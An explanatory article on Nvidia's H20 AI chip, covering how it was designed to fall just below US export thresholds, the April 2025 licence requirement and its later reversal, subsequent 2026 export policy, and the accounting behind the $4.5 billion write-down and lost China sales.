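# Nvidia's H20 chip and the April 2025 US licence requirement and write-down

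## How the H20 was designed to fit US export limits

The H20 is a data-centre chip for artificial intelligence (AI) that the US company Nvidia designed for customers in China. It belongs to the Hopper generation of Nvidia chips, like the better-known H100, but has only about 15% of the H100's peak computing power, because US export rules of October 2023 prevented Chinese buyers from getting much more powerful chips. Nvidia began selling the H20 in 2024 without needing an export licence. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told the company that exports of the chip to China now required one, and Nvidia later booked a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

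### Training, inference and export licences

The AI models behind chatbots consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running vast amounts of text through the model and correcting it. Inference runs the trained model to produce answers. Both process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training a large model requires a great deal of computing power. It also requires high interconnect bandwidth (the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips each second), because the work is spread across thousands of chips. Inference often depends more on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its own memory each second.

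The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and applies export controls. Its main tool is the licence requirement, which bars exporters from sending an item to certain places or buyers without government permission. For advanced AI chips bound for China, BIS starts from a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the 2023 rules, so a licence requirement comes close to a ban. A company that wanted to keep selling AI chips in China therefore had good reason to build ones that did not need a licence.

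### The A800, the H800 and the 2023 rule

The first controls of this kind came in October 2022. They stopped exports to China of AI chips equal to or better than Nvidia's 2020 A100, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. BIS required a licence only for chips that reached both a computing power limit and an interconnect bandwidth limit. Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay below the interconnect limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The A800 and H800 were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips.

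The H800 performed almost as well as the H100. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a report by engineers at the Chinese payments company Ant Group, lists the H800 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the same as the H100, with links of 400 gigabytes a second compared with the H100's 900. Slower links hinder training, but engineers can work around them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that argued in April 2025 for stopping H20 exports. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, and on 23 October that year the US government told it to stop exporting the chip immediately.

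The reason was a new rule, issued six days earlier, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) explained that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS dropped the interconnect test, so slow links no longer exempted a chip, and judged chips by their total computing power and their computing power per unit of area. It added the area measure to stop buyers from combining a larger number of smaller chips into an equally powerful system. CSET suggests that BIS did not simply lower the old limit on computing power, from 4,800 to 1,600 on its scale, because that would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming cards that the government did not want to control. Computing power per unit of area separates newer, more efficient chips from older ones.

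The new rule did not limit memory bandwidth. It also dropped the interconnect test, which left the links between chips unrestricted. Nvidia took advantage of both omissions when it designed the H20.

### The H20 against the thresholds

The rule's technical notes define total processing performance (TPP) as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. In practice, TPP is the datasheet's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result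 counts. The calculation must use the "dense" figure, which excludes the speed-up that some chips get from skipping zeros.

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which CSET equates with manufacturing processes of about 16 nanometres or finer. A Commerce Department official clarified in November 2023 that the area includes memory caches on the die but not separate stacks of memory.

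For the H20 the inputs are 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and a die of about 814 square millimetres:

- TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368 (the 16-bit figure, 148 × 16, gives the same result)
- Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure includes the speed-up from skipping zeros. Without it, the rate is half that, 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832 and a performance density of about 19.4.

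These inputs need checking because Nvidia did not make an H20 datasheet easy to find. When a would-be buyer posting as 12150073 asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, the reply was to contact the sales team. The 8-bit peak of 296 trillion operations per second appears in a retailer's listing reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*, and again in the report from Ant Group, which runs H20s on a very large scale. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, tested a working H20 cluster and reached 89% of that peak, about what one would expect if the listing is right. The evidence for the die area is weaker, as it comes from a table drafted by the Wikipedia user SHJX. But TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives performance densities of 2.9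 for the H20 and 19.4 for the H100, and dividing each chip's TPP by its density yields about 816 square millimetres for both, so they evidently share a die size.

The thresholds are in entry 3A090 of the control list. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, which need a regular licence. Paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker data-centre chips, which an exporter could send to China under a licence exception after notifying BIS and giving it 25 days to object.

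| Test | H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) | H100 (TPP 15,832, density 19.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a: TPP of 4,800 or more | No | Yes |
| 3A090.a: TPP of 1,600 or more, density of 5.92 or more | No, density too low | Yes |
| 3A090.b: TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800, density from 1.6 to under 5.92 | No, TPP too low by 32 | No, both too high |
| 3A090.b: TPP of 1,600 or more, density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | No, density too low | No, density too high |

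The H20's TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Another 4 trillion 8-bit operations a second would have put the chip inside 3A090.b. The density limit left more room, since a chip with a die this large could reach a TPP of about 2,600 before its density hit 3.2. The same computing power on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have exceeded that limit. The H20 stayed below it because Nvidia used a full-size Hopper die, even though the chip has only a fraction of the H100's computing power.

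*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. The chip fell instead under much older and broader entries, identified by IFP as 3A991 or 4A994, which cover anything faster than 8 trillion operations a second. Those entries did not require a licence for China based on performance. BIS kept separate restrictions on certain uses, including supercomputers, and these restrictions became important in April 2025.

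### Why a chip with little computing power generates text quickly

| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, 8-bit dense (trillion operations a second) | 296 | 1,979 |
| Memory size | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W |

Nvidia reduced the H20's computing performance, the only quantity BIS measured, and kept or raised its other specifications. The H20 has more than twice the interconnect bandwidth of the banned H800 because BIS no longer limited it.

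The cut severely affects training, which consists largely of big matrix multiplications that keep a chip's arithmetic units busy. Matching the peak arithmetic performance of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, so training on H20s is slow and expensive, though not impossible. IFP notes that the Chinese company Tencent mentions H20s in the public code for its Hunyuan-Large model, although the instructions there cover only fine-tuning, the later and smaller part of training.

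Inference has two stages, which strain different parts of the chip. The model first reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives two simple upper limits on tokens per second. The memory limit is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model, and the arithmetic limit is the peak operations per second divided by roughly twice the number of parameters.

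A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 70 gigabytes and fits on either an H20 or an H100. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, and the H100 3,350. For a single request, ignoring all other overheads, the H20 can therefore generate about 57 tokens a second (4,000 ÷ 70) and the H100 about 48 (3,350 ÷ 70). The H20 is 19% faster because it has 19% more memory bandwidth. It uses under 3% of its arithmetic capacity, so the computing power that Nvidia removed would have gone unused here.

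The H100 generates the answer more slowly than the H20 but reads the prompt faster. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so reading a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes at least 4.7 seconds on the H20 and 0.7 seconds on the H100. The H20 needs an answer of about 1,200 tokens to make up the difference. As a rough rule for this example, it finishes first when the answer is longer than about an eighth of the prompt. The H20 is therefore better suited to the "reasoning" models that became common from late 2024, which write out long chains of working, than to summarising a long document in a paragraph.

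Real services usually group requests into batches, so that the chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for many users. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this moves generation away from the memory limit and towards the computing limit. Liu calculates that the H20 reaches its computing limit at about 74 operations for each byte it reads from memory, against about 590 for the H100. In the 70-billion-parameter example, each request in the batch adds two operations per byte, so the H20's output stops rising at around 37 simultaneous requests and the H100's at around 295. The H100 overtakes the H20 at around 44 requests, and at its maximum it produces more than six times as many tokens. These figures are idealised. In practice the chip must also fetch each user's stored context from memory, which raises the batch size at which the H100 overtakes, and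 the H100's smaller memory limits how many contexts it can hold.

Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2023, before the H20 went on sale, that it was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference with large language models. The simple calculation supports a very similar figure for generation under light load. IFP later repeated the estimate as a general statement about inference, which is too broad.

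Published measurements support this, though no team ran both chips on the same model under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues at Ant Group served DeepSeek's R1 model on H20s with prompts of 4,096 tokens. Each eight-chip server read 16,500 tokens a second and generated 5,700. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 tokens in and 22,300 out per second for each eight-chip H100 server, or 3.2 and 3.9 times as many. Its prompts were half as long and its cluster was larger, both of which probably raised the H100 figures. The H800 also generated more tokens per chip than the H20. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 generated tokens a second per H800, while the Ant Group team got about 710 per H20. The team also found that the H20's gains from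 larger batches tapered off, and that with 64 or more requests per chip it could not generate tokens quickly enough to meet their service targets.

The H20 compares far better under light load. In August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* reported 271 tokens a second for a single request on one server of H20s, using a later version of the chip with 141 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's much newer B300 reached 383.7 tokens a second, only 1.42 times as fast. Careful software accounts for part of that result, but memory bandwidth also matters most under light load.

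The H20 was good at answering a modest number of users quickly but mediocre at serving as many users as possible. Buyers in China could not legally import the H100, so it was seldom a practical alternative.

### Launch, prices and sales

Patel and colleagues published the H20's specifications on 9 November 2023, just over three weeks after BIS issued the new rule and before it took effect. Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and of two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. Patel's team expected mass production within a month, but it took longer. According to Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, the H20 reached China in small batches in early 2024, with larger supplies to follow in the second quarter. Nvidia was effectively absent from the high end of the Chinese market for about four months.

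Early H20 prices ranged from $12,000 to $15,000 per chip. A server with eight H20s cost about $200,000, compared with $280,000 for the H800 server it replaced. Buyers paid 71% of the old price for 15% of the computing power, which made the H20 poor value for training. It was better value for generating text because it had about a fifth more memory bandwidth than the H800.

Nvidia also had to compete in China with Huawei's Ascend 910B, which sold for about $17,000, more than the H20. Tom's Hardware relays that the Huawei chip did better than the H20 at 32-bit arithmetic but had slower interconnect. Patel and colleagues placed the Huawei chip's performance between that of the A100 and the H100, and noted that several large Chinese cloud companies were buying it.

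Nvidia's H20 sales in 2024 are uncertain. IFP, citing SemiAnalysis among others, says that Nvidia made at least one million, which would be worth $12 billion at $12,000 each. But according to McGuire, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected the company to make four to five million AI chips in 2025, double the 2024 number. A million H20s would then be 40–50% of the AI chips Nvidia made in 2024, which seems high for a product aimed at one country, though the estimate may still be right to within a factor of about two. Demand was strong by early 2025, when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at IFP's assumed price.

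Nvidia has since said that it sold the H20 "with the approval of the previous administration", meaning the Biden administration. This approval cannot have been an export licence, because the chip did not need one on performance grounds. The H20 also did not go through the notification procedure for 3A090.b chips, which would have given BIS a formal chance to object. Nvidia could mean that it showed officials the design, or that it asked BIS for a classification, in which the agency confirms which entry of the control list an item falls under. It could also mean only that the Biden administration wrote limits that the H20 met, knew about the chip by November 2023, and let sales continue until it left office. In each case, the government had accepted the chip under the rules then in force but had not promised to keep those rules. CSET noted in 2023 that the Biden administration expected to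 update them every year.

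## The April 2025 licence requirement and what became of it

### From calls for a ban to the notice of 9 April

Pressure to restrict the H20 grew after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Within days, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House of Representatives' China committee asked the White House to consider controls on the chip. In April, IFP set out the technical case for restricting the H20. Reasoning models do much of their computation at inference, and developers also use inference to write synthetic training data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its attempts scored. A chip good at inference could therefore help develop new models as well as run finished ones.

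In early April Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, that the White House then put its planned controls on the H20 on hold. In the version carried by The Public's Radio, their two unnamed sources said that officials had been working on the controls for months and had been ready to impose them that week. The White House changed course after Nvidia promised new investment in US data centres.

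NPR reported the reprieve on 9 April, the same day the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. The reprieve may have been real and lasted a few days, or NPR's sources may not have known what other officials were about to do. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", which suggests that its duration had been unclear until then. Nvidia told investors about the requirement the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2025), the filing that US companies use to announce important events, and estimated the cost at up to $5.5 billion.

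Some of Nvidia's biggest Chinese customers apparently had no earlier warning. Reuters reported on 16 April, citing two people familiar with the matter, that large cloud companies were still expecting H20 deliveries by the end of the year. Nvidia's US competitor Intel had told its clients about new licence requirements the week before, according to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* (2025), which relays the *Financial Times*.

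### A notice to one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the requirement through an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling a particular company that certain exports now need a licence, rather than by publishing a rule. Nvidia did not name the legal basis in its filing, but its wording suggests section 744.23 of the export regulations, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. Nvidia wrote that the requirement addressed the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China". Paragraph (b) of the section allows BIS to send a notice where there is an "unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" listed end uses, which include supercomputers in China.

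Paragraph (a) already required a licence for chips going into a Chinese supercomputer, including chips in the low-level entries that covered the H20. But it applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of that use, which in export law includes being aware of a high probability of it. The notice required Nvidia to get a licence for H20s even without such knowledge about the buyer. BIS did not have to show that any H20 had reached a supercomputer. IFP later described the notice as a finding that H20 exports violated the restrictions, but Nvidia's filing mentions only a risk.

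The notice applied to every buyer in China, although the regulations describe the power behind it as covering "a specific export" to "a certain end-user". BIS had also used a similar power broadly in August 2022, when it told Nvidia that the A100 and H100 needed licences because of the risk of military use. It replaced that notice with a published rule within two months, but published no equivalent rule for the H20, so outsiders know the H20 terms only from what companies chose to disclose.

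Section 744.23 also required BIS to review licence applications for China with a presumption of denial, with a few exceptions that allowed case-by-case review. One exception applied where a foreign product outside the section's licence requirements did the same job. Nvidia might have cited Huawei's Ascend chips as such a product, but IFP argued that Huawei could make only about a million of its newest model, the 910C, before it ran short of components it had stockpiled or bought through shell companies.

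### Bandwidth in place of computing power

The requirement covered exports to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries in group D:5. These countries are under a US arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. They include Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not Singapore or Malaysia, which often feature in reports of chip smuggling. Suppliers also needed a licence to deliver anywhere in the world to a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of the listed countries. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dates this headquarters test to November 2023 for the advanced chips on the control list. The notice extended it to the H20.

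The licence requirement also shifted the controls from computing power to bandwidth. The notice covered the H20 by name and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 rule had not limited any of these. Manufacturers could no longer avoid the controls by cutting arithmetic performance alone.

Unlike Nvidia, Intel gave numerical limits. investingLive, summarising the same *Financial Times* report, lists three, and a chip that reached any one of them needed a licence. The H20 figures below combine 900 gigabytes a second for the chip's links to other chips with 128 for its connection to its host computer.

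| Measure | Limit Intel gave its clients | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 1,400 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Input-output bandwidth | 1,100 GB/s | about 1,030 GB/s |
| Both together | 1,700 GB/s | about 5,030 GB/s |

The newspaper reported that the H20 far exceeded these limits. It does far exceed the limits on memory bandwidth and on the combined figure, but its input-output bandwidth is slightly below the limit. The large excess came from memory bandwidth, the feature that made the chip good at generating text.

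Nvidia's next design suggests that BIS sent each company the same limits, although it could have sent different ones. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX6000D, a newer chip for China, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes a second. That is 0.1% below the limit that Intel described, an even narrower margin than the H20 had under the TPP threshold.

Fortune (2025) reported the day after Nvidia's filing that the requirement also covered the MI308, the chip that Nvidia's rival AMD sold in China. AMD put its possible charge at up to $800 million. Because the notices affected three manufacturers, they worked much like a general rule, though only the companies and the government could read them.

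### How many H20s make a supercomputer

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system with peak computing power of at least 200 petaflops in single-precision (32-bit) arithmetic, or 100 petaflops in double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The volume is equivalent to about 6,400 square feet (600 square metres) of floor filled with racks six and a half feet tall.

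| Arithmetic | Limit | Peak of one H20 | H20s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 200 petaflops | 44 trillion operations a second | 4,546 |
| TF32 | 200 petaflops | 74 trillion operations a second | 2,703 |
| 64-bit | 100 petaflops | 1 trillion operations a second | 100,000 |

IFP's estimate of about 2,700 chips uses TF32, a format that occupies 32 bits in memory but multiplies numbers with roughly the precision of a 16-bit format. Engineers normally use "single-precision" to mean full 32-bit arithmetic, so 4,546 is probably the better number. In a standard layout that IFP worked out, 2,703 H20s occupy about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. At the same density, 4,546 would occupy about 26,000 cubic feet, well inside the limit.

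This is a small cluster by industry standards. At $12,000 each, its chips would cost $55 million, about 0.3% of the reported $16 billion in orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. To keep every cluster below the threshold, the three companies would have had to divide their 1.3 million chips among nearly 300 clusters, or almost 500 on IFP's count. Alternatively, they could have spread the racks over more than 1.6 times the usual space, since the definition depends on how much computing power fits in a given volume. Companies don't normally build data centres in either way, so if the orders had gone through, some of the chips would almost certainly have ended up in what BIS calls a supercomputer.

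IFP went further and argued that this had already happened. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a news report from 15 April, quotes IFP's claim that Tencent had put H20s into a data centre where it trained a large model, "very likely in breach" of the supercomputer rule. The direct evidence is thin, because Tencent's Hunyuan-Large code links H20s only to fine-tuning, which can take far fewer chips than the main training run. IFP also cites an outside analysis that concluded Tencent used H20s.

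Its other argument is about time. Training Hunyuan-Large reportedly took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. An H20 can perform at most 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of the peak. The training time is the number of operations divided by the number of chips, the peak rate and the share of the peak achieved:

- With 2,700 chips, 3.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,700 × 148 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 22 million seconds, or a little over eight months
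- With 4,545 chips, the same calculation gives about 13 million seconds, or five months

IFP estimated four to nine months, using the lower number of chips and a range of efficiencies. It thought that Tencent would not have waited so long, given that DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in under two months. Eight months would have been difficult, because H20s reached China in quantity only from the second quarter of 2024 and Tencent released the model that November. Five months would just about have fitted. Tencent may well have had a larger cluster, but with the threshold at 4,546 chips the timing does not show that it did.

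IFP's similar claim about DeepSeek is even weaker. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using have a combined 32-bit peak of about 137 petaflops, which is below the limit. They exceed it only if TF32 counts.

The government's stated reason was therefore sound as a prediction about the pending orders, whatever Tencent had done before, but it does not explain the timing or the choice of limits very well. The supercomputer rule dated from 2022, and the same risk existed throughout 2024, when Nvidia was selling H20s freely. Bandwidth is also not part of the definition of a supercomputer. Officials worried only about supercomputers could have limited 32-bit performance or the number of chips per customer. Limits on memory bandwidth make more sense as a response to the growing importance of inference, and the supercomputer provision let BIS impose them quickly without writing a new rule.

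### The reversal and Beijing's response

Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that it was applying to resume H20 sales in China and that the US government had assured it that licences would be granted. Fortune (2025) described the change as part of a trade truce with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked it to talks over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Neither explanation addressed the security concerns about supercomputers for which the administration had imposed the requirement three months earlier. The administration was now treating the requirement as something it could trade.

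The Commerce Department issued the first licences in August. Trump confirmed that in return the government would take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, and that AMD had agreed to the same share for the MI308. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the main export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials had said they expected to receive 15% or more but had not published a regulation requiring it.

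By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by US lawmakers for exported chips to carry tracking and location functions. IFP had recommended such a function in April to help detect smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. In August Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, and Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers to stop work on it. Later H20 sales were tiny compared with the large orders of early 2025.

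US policy was enough to stop H20 sales from April to July. After August, Nvidia had permission to sell to some customers but still sold very little, which is why Beijing's response matters for judging the licence requirement.

### The H20's legal status since 2026

The US government next turned to the H200, a Hopper chip with the full computing power of the H100 and more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips exported to China if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H20 is far below both limits, but it does not fit the policy well.

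The new policy applies to chips that already needed a licence because of their place on the control list, but the H20 needs one because of the notice. The policy's conditions are another obstacle. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS issued the rule, and exports to China, measured in total computing power, may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers of the same product. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and if it had sold none to US customers, the export limit would be zero. Read literally, the policy gives the H200 an easier route to China than the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H200's computing power. BIS can still license H20s, as it did in August 2025, but the published policy gives Nvidia little support for an application.

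The government also found a firmer way to collect its share. The January policy covers only exports from the United States, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment there before it leaves. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States on their way to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that they then incur a 25% import tariff, which avoids the problem of taxing exports.

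BIS changed the rules again on 19 November 2026 to deal with remote access. Export controls had not previously stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power in other countries, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (equivalent to about 760 H100s) to companies from China or another D:5 country. The control applies to chips in entries 3A090 and 4A090, so it does not cover the H20, which is in neither. None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists affects notices to individual companies.

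Two days earlier, Nvidia had said it was no longer shipping any licensed Hopper data-centre products to China. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products in the quarter to 25 October, but it left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

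As of early December 2026, no published rule has replaced the April 2025 notice, so the H20 still appears to need a licence for export to China. Nvidia could ship it under any licences that remain valid, but the company has no current plans to do so.

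## How the $5.5 billion estimate became a $4.5 billion charge

### Why a licence requirement causes a loss

Nvidia lost money in April 2025 because it had already bought or ordered parts for H20s that it no longer expected to sell, not because it was fined. US accounting rules value inventory at its cost or at what the company can expect to earn by selling it, whichever is lower. While Chinese customers were waiting for H20s, Nvidia could value each chip at cost. Once a sale needed a licence that the government would probably refuse, the expected proceeds fell to almost nothing, and Nvidia had to record the difference as an expense called an inventory provision.

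Purchase obligations cause a similar loss on goods that have not yet arrived. Nvidia orders silicon, memory and assembly from other companies, and the wait can exceed 12 months. It places "non-cancellable and non-returnable" orders well in advance, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator. Some agreements let Nvidia cancel or reschedule before an order becomes firm, possibly at a cost. Otherwise it must take the components or pay the supplier to settle. A company has to book this kind of loss when it becomes apparent, even if the bill comes months later.

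Nvidia received the notice 18 days before the first quarter of its fiscal year 2026 ended on 27 April, so the whole cost fell in that quarter. In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) with investors on 28 May, Colette Kress, then chief financial officer, complained that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock. A grace period would have reduced the charge, but only by letting Nvidia sell the chips to buyers the government wanted to block.

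### From the April estimate to the May charge

In its April filing, Nvidia (2025) expected charges of "up to approximately $5.5 billion" for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. Its shares closed about 7% lower the next day, 16 April. The drop took nearly $190 billion off Nvidia's market value, more than 30 times the estimated charge, so the charge alone cannot explain it. Part of the fall followed the wider US market, which also dropped that day, and investors were probably more worried about future sales in China and further controls than about unsold stock.

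The final H20 charge, which Nvidia announced on 28 May, was $4.538 billion. The quarterly filing splits it into two parts:

- $1.9 billion in inventory provisions for H20 stock
- $2.6 billion for H20 purchase obligations

More than half of the charge was therefore for goods that Nvidia had ordered but not yet received. Nvidia still had to pay or settle much of this amount. Its liability for excess purchase obligations on all products rose from $2.1 billion to $4.3 billion over the quarter. Some write-downs are routine in a business that orders so far ahead, but not on this scale. Nvidia's provisions for excess stock and orders came to $5.3 billion across all products, compared with $393 million in the same quarter a year earlier.

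Nvidia said the charge was almost $1 billion below its estimate because it could reuse certain materials, but did not say which ones. Memory and unfinished silicon are plausible candidates, since the H20 evidently has the same die size as the H100 and Nvidia was still selling other Hopper chips. The April estimate was also for "up to" $5.5 billion, so a somewhat lower charge was always likely.

### The effect on margin and earnings

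Nvidia included the charge in its cost of revenue, which reduced its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the products. In its results for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) gave adjusted figures with and without the charge. These leave out employee share awards, acquisition costs and a few smaller items.

| Adjusted figures, first quarter of fiscal 2026 | With the H20 charge | Without it |
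|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $44,062 million | $44,062 million |
| Gross profit | $26,858 million | $31,396 million |
| Gross margin | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Net income | $19,894 million | $23,635 million |
| Earnings per share | $0.81 | $0.96 |

The gap in gross profit is exactly $4,538 million, or 10.3% of revenue, which is the whole difference between the two margins. The gap in net income is smaller because the charge also reduced Nvidia's tax. The company's usual adjustments carry a tax effect of $694 million, which rises to $1,491 million when it adds back the H20 charge. The difference is the tax saving:

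- Tax saving = 1,491 − 694 = $797 million, or 17.6% of the charge
- Cost after tax = 4,538 − 797 = $3,741 million
- Cost per share = 3,741 ÷ 24,611 million shares ≈ $0.15

Without the H20 charge, Nvidia's adjusted margin would still have fallen by about two points that quarter, from 73.5% in the previous one. The company attributed that decline to the early production of more complex data-centre systems.

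The charge was large for a single product but manageable for Nvidia. It equalled a little over nine days of the quarter's revenue. Revenue for the quarter was still 69% higher than a year earlier. Net income under standard accounting rules fell 15% from the previous quarter, to $18.8 billion. Without the charge and its tax effect, it would have risen about 2%. Nvidia also spent $14.5 billion buying back its own shares during the quarter, more than three times the charge.

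### Lost sales and the $15 billion figure

The H20 charge covers money that Nvidia had spent or promised to spend. The sales Nvidia lost because the rules changed are not in the charge or anywhere else in the accounts, and outsiders have only the company's estimates of them.

| Period in 2025 | H20 revenue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 8 April | $4.6 billion | Sold |
| 9 to 27 April | $2.5 billion | Not shipped |
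| 28 April to 27 July | About $8.0 billion | Expected loss |

The lost sales in the table add up to $10.5 billion. The $2.5 billion for the last 19 days of the first quarter implies that Nvidia would have sold H20s at about twice the daily rate of the previous 72 days. That is possible if it had scheduled many deliveries for the end of the quarter, or if customers were rushing to buy before a ban. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research said on the May call that the $8 billion for the second quarter was roughly $3 billion more than most people had expected. Kress confirmed the figure, but called it "a possibility" for what the company's forecast would have contained. Nvidia forecast total revenue of $45 billion for the second quarter, so the missing H20 orders would have raised the forecast by 18%.

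Adding the $4.5 billion charge to the $10.5 billion of lost revenue counts some of the damage twice. Suppose a chip costs $4,000 to make and sells for $12,000. If Nvidia sells it, it makes $8,000. If Nvidia has already paid for the chip and cannot sell it, it loses $4,000, so it is $12,000 worse off than if it had sold it. Adding the lost revenue to the write-off would give $16,000. If Nvidia had not yet committed any money to the chip, it would be only $8,000 worse off, because it would save the cost of making it.

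By the same reasoning, if the written-off stock and components were meant for the lost orders, as Kress indicated, the requirement cost the whole business no more before tax than the revenue it lost. The exact amount depends on how much of the production cost Nvidia could still avoid, which it has not disclosed.

The mistaken sum comes to $15 billion, which happens to match a figure for lost sales that Huang had given earlier in May. On the call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya asked Kress how the $8 billion fitted with the $15 billion, and whether some of the loss would come in later quarters. Kress listed the $4.6 billion, the $2.5 billion and the $8 billion. She then said that Nvidia had also received orders for later periods that it could not fill, and had taken these into account in the write-down. She did not confirm the $15 billion or put a value on the later orders.

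Her answer fits best with $15 billion as the total of all lost orders, including about $4.5 billion for delivery after July. The match between that $4.5 billion and the charge is probably a coincidence. Nvidia's published estimate of the charge was still $5.5 billion when Huang gave his figure, and adding that to $10.5 billion would have produced $16 billion. Huang may instead have meant all the H20 revenue that Nvidia had planned for the first half of its fiscal year, which also comes to about $15 billion, including the $4.6 billion it did receive. In that case, he overstated the lost sales by almost half.

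### What happened to the written-off chips

Kress told investors on the May call that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China". Huang said Nvidia was writing off inventory that "cannot be sold or repurposed". Kress had said earlier in the call that the company was reusing some materials, so Huang's remark can only have applied to the rest.

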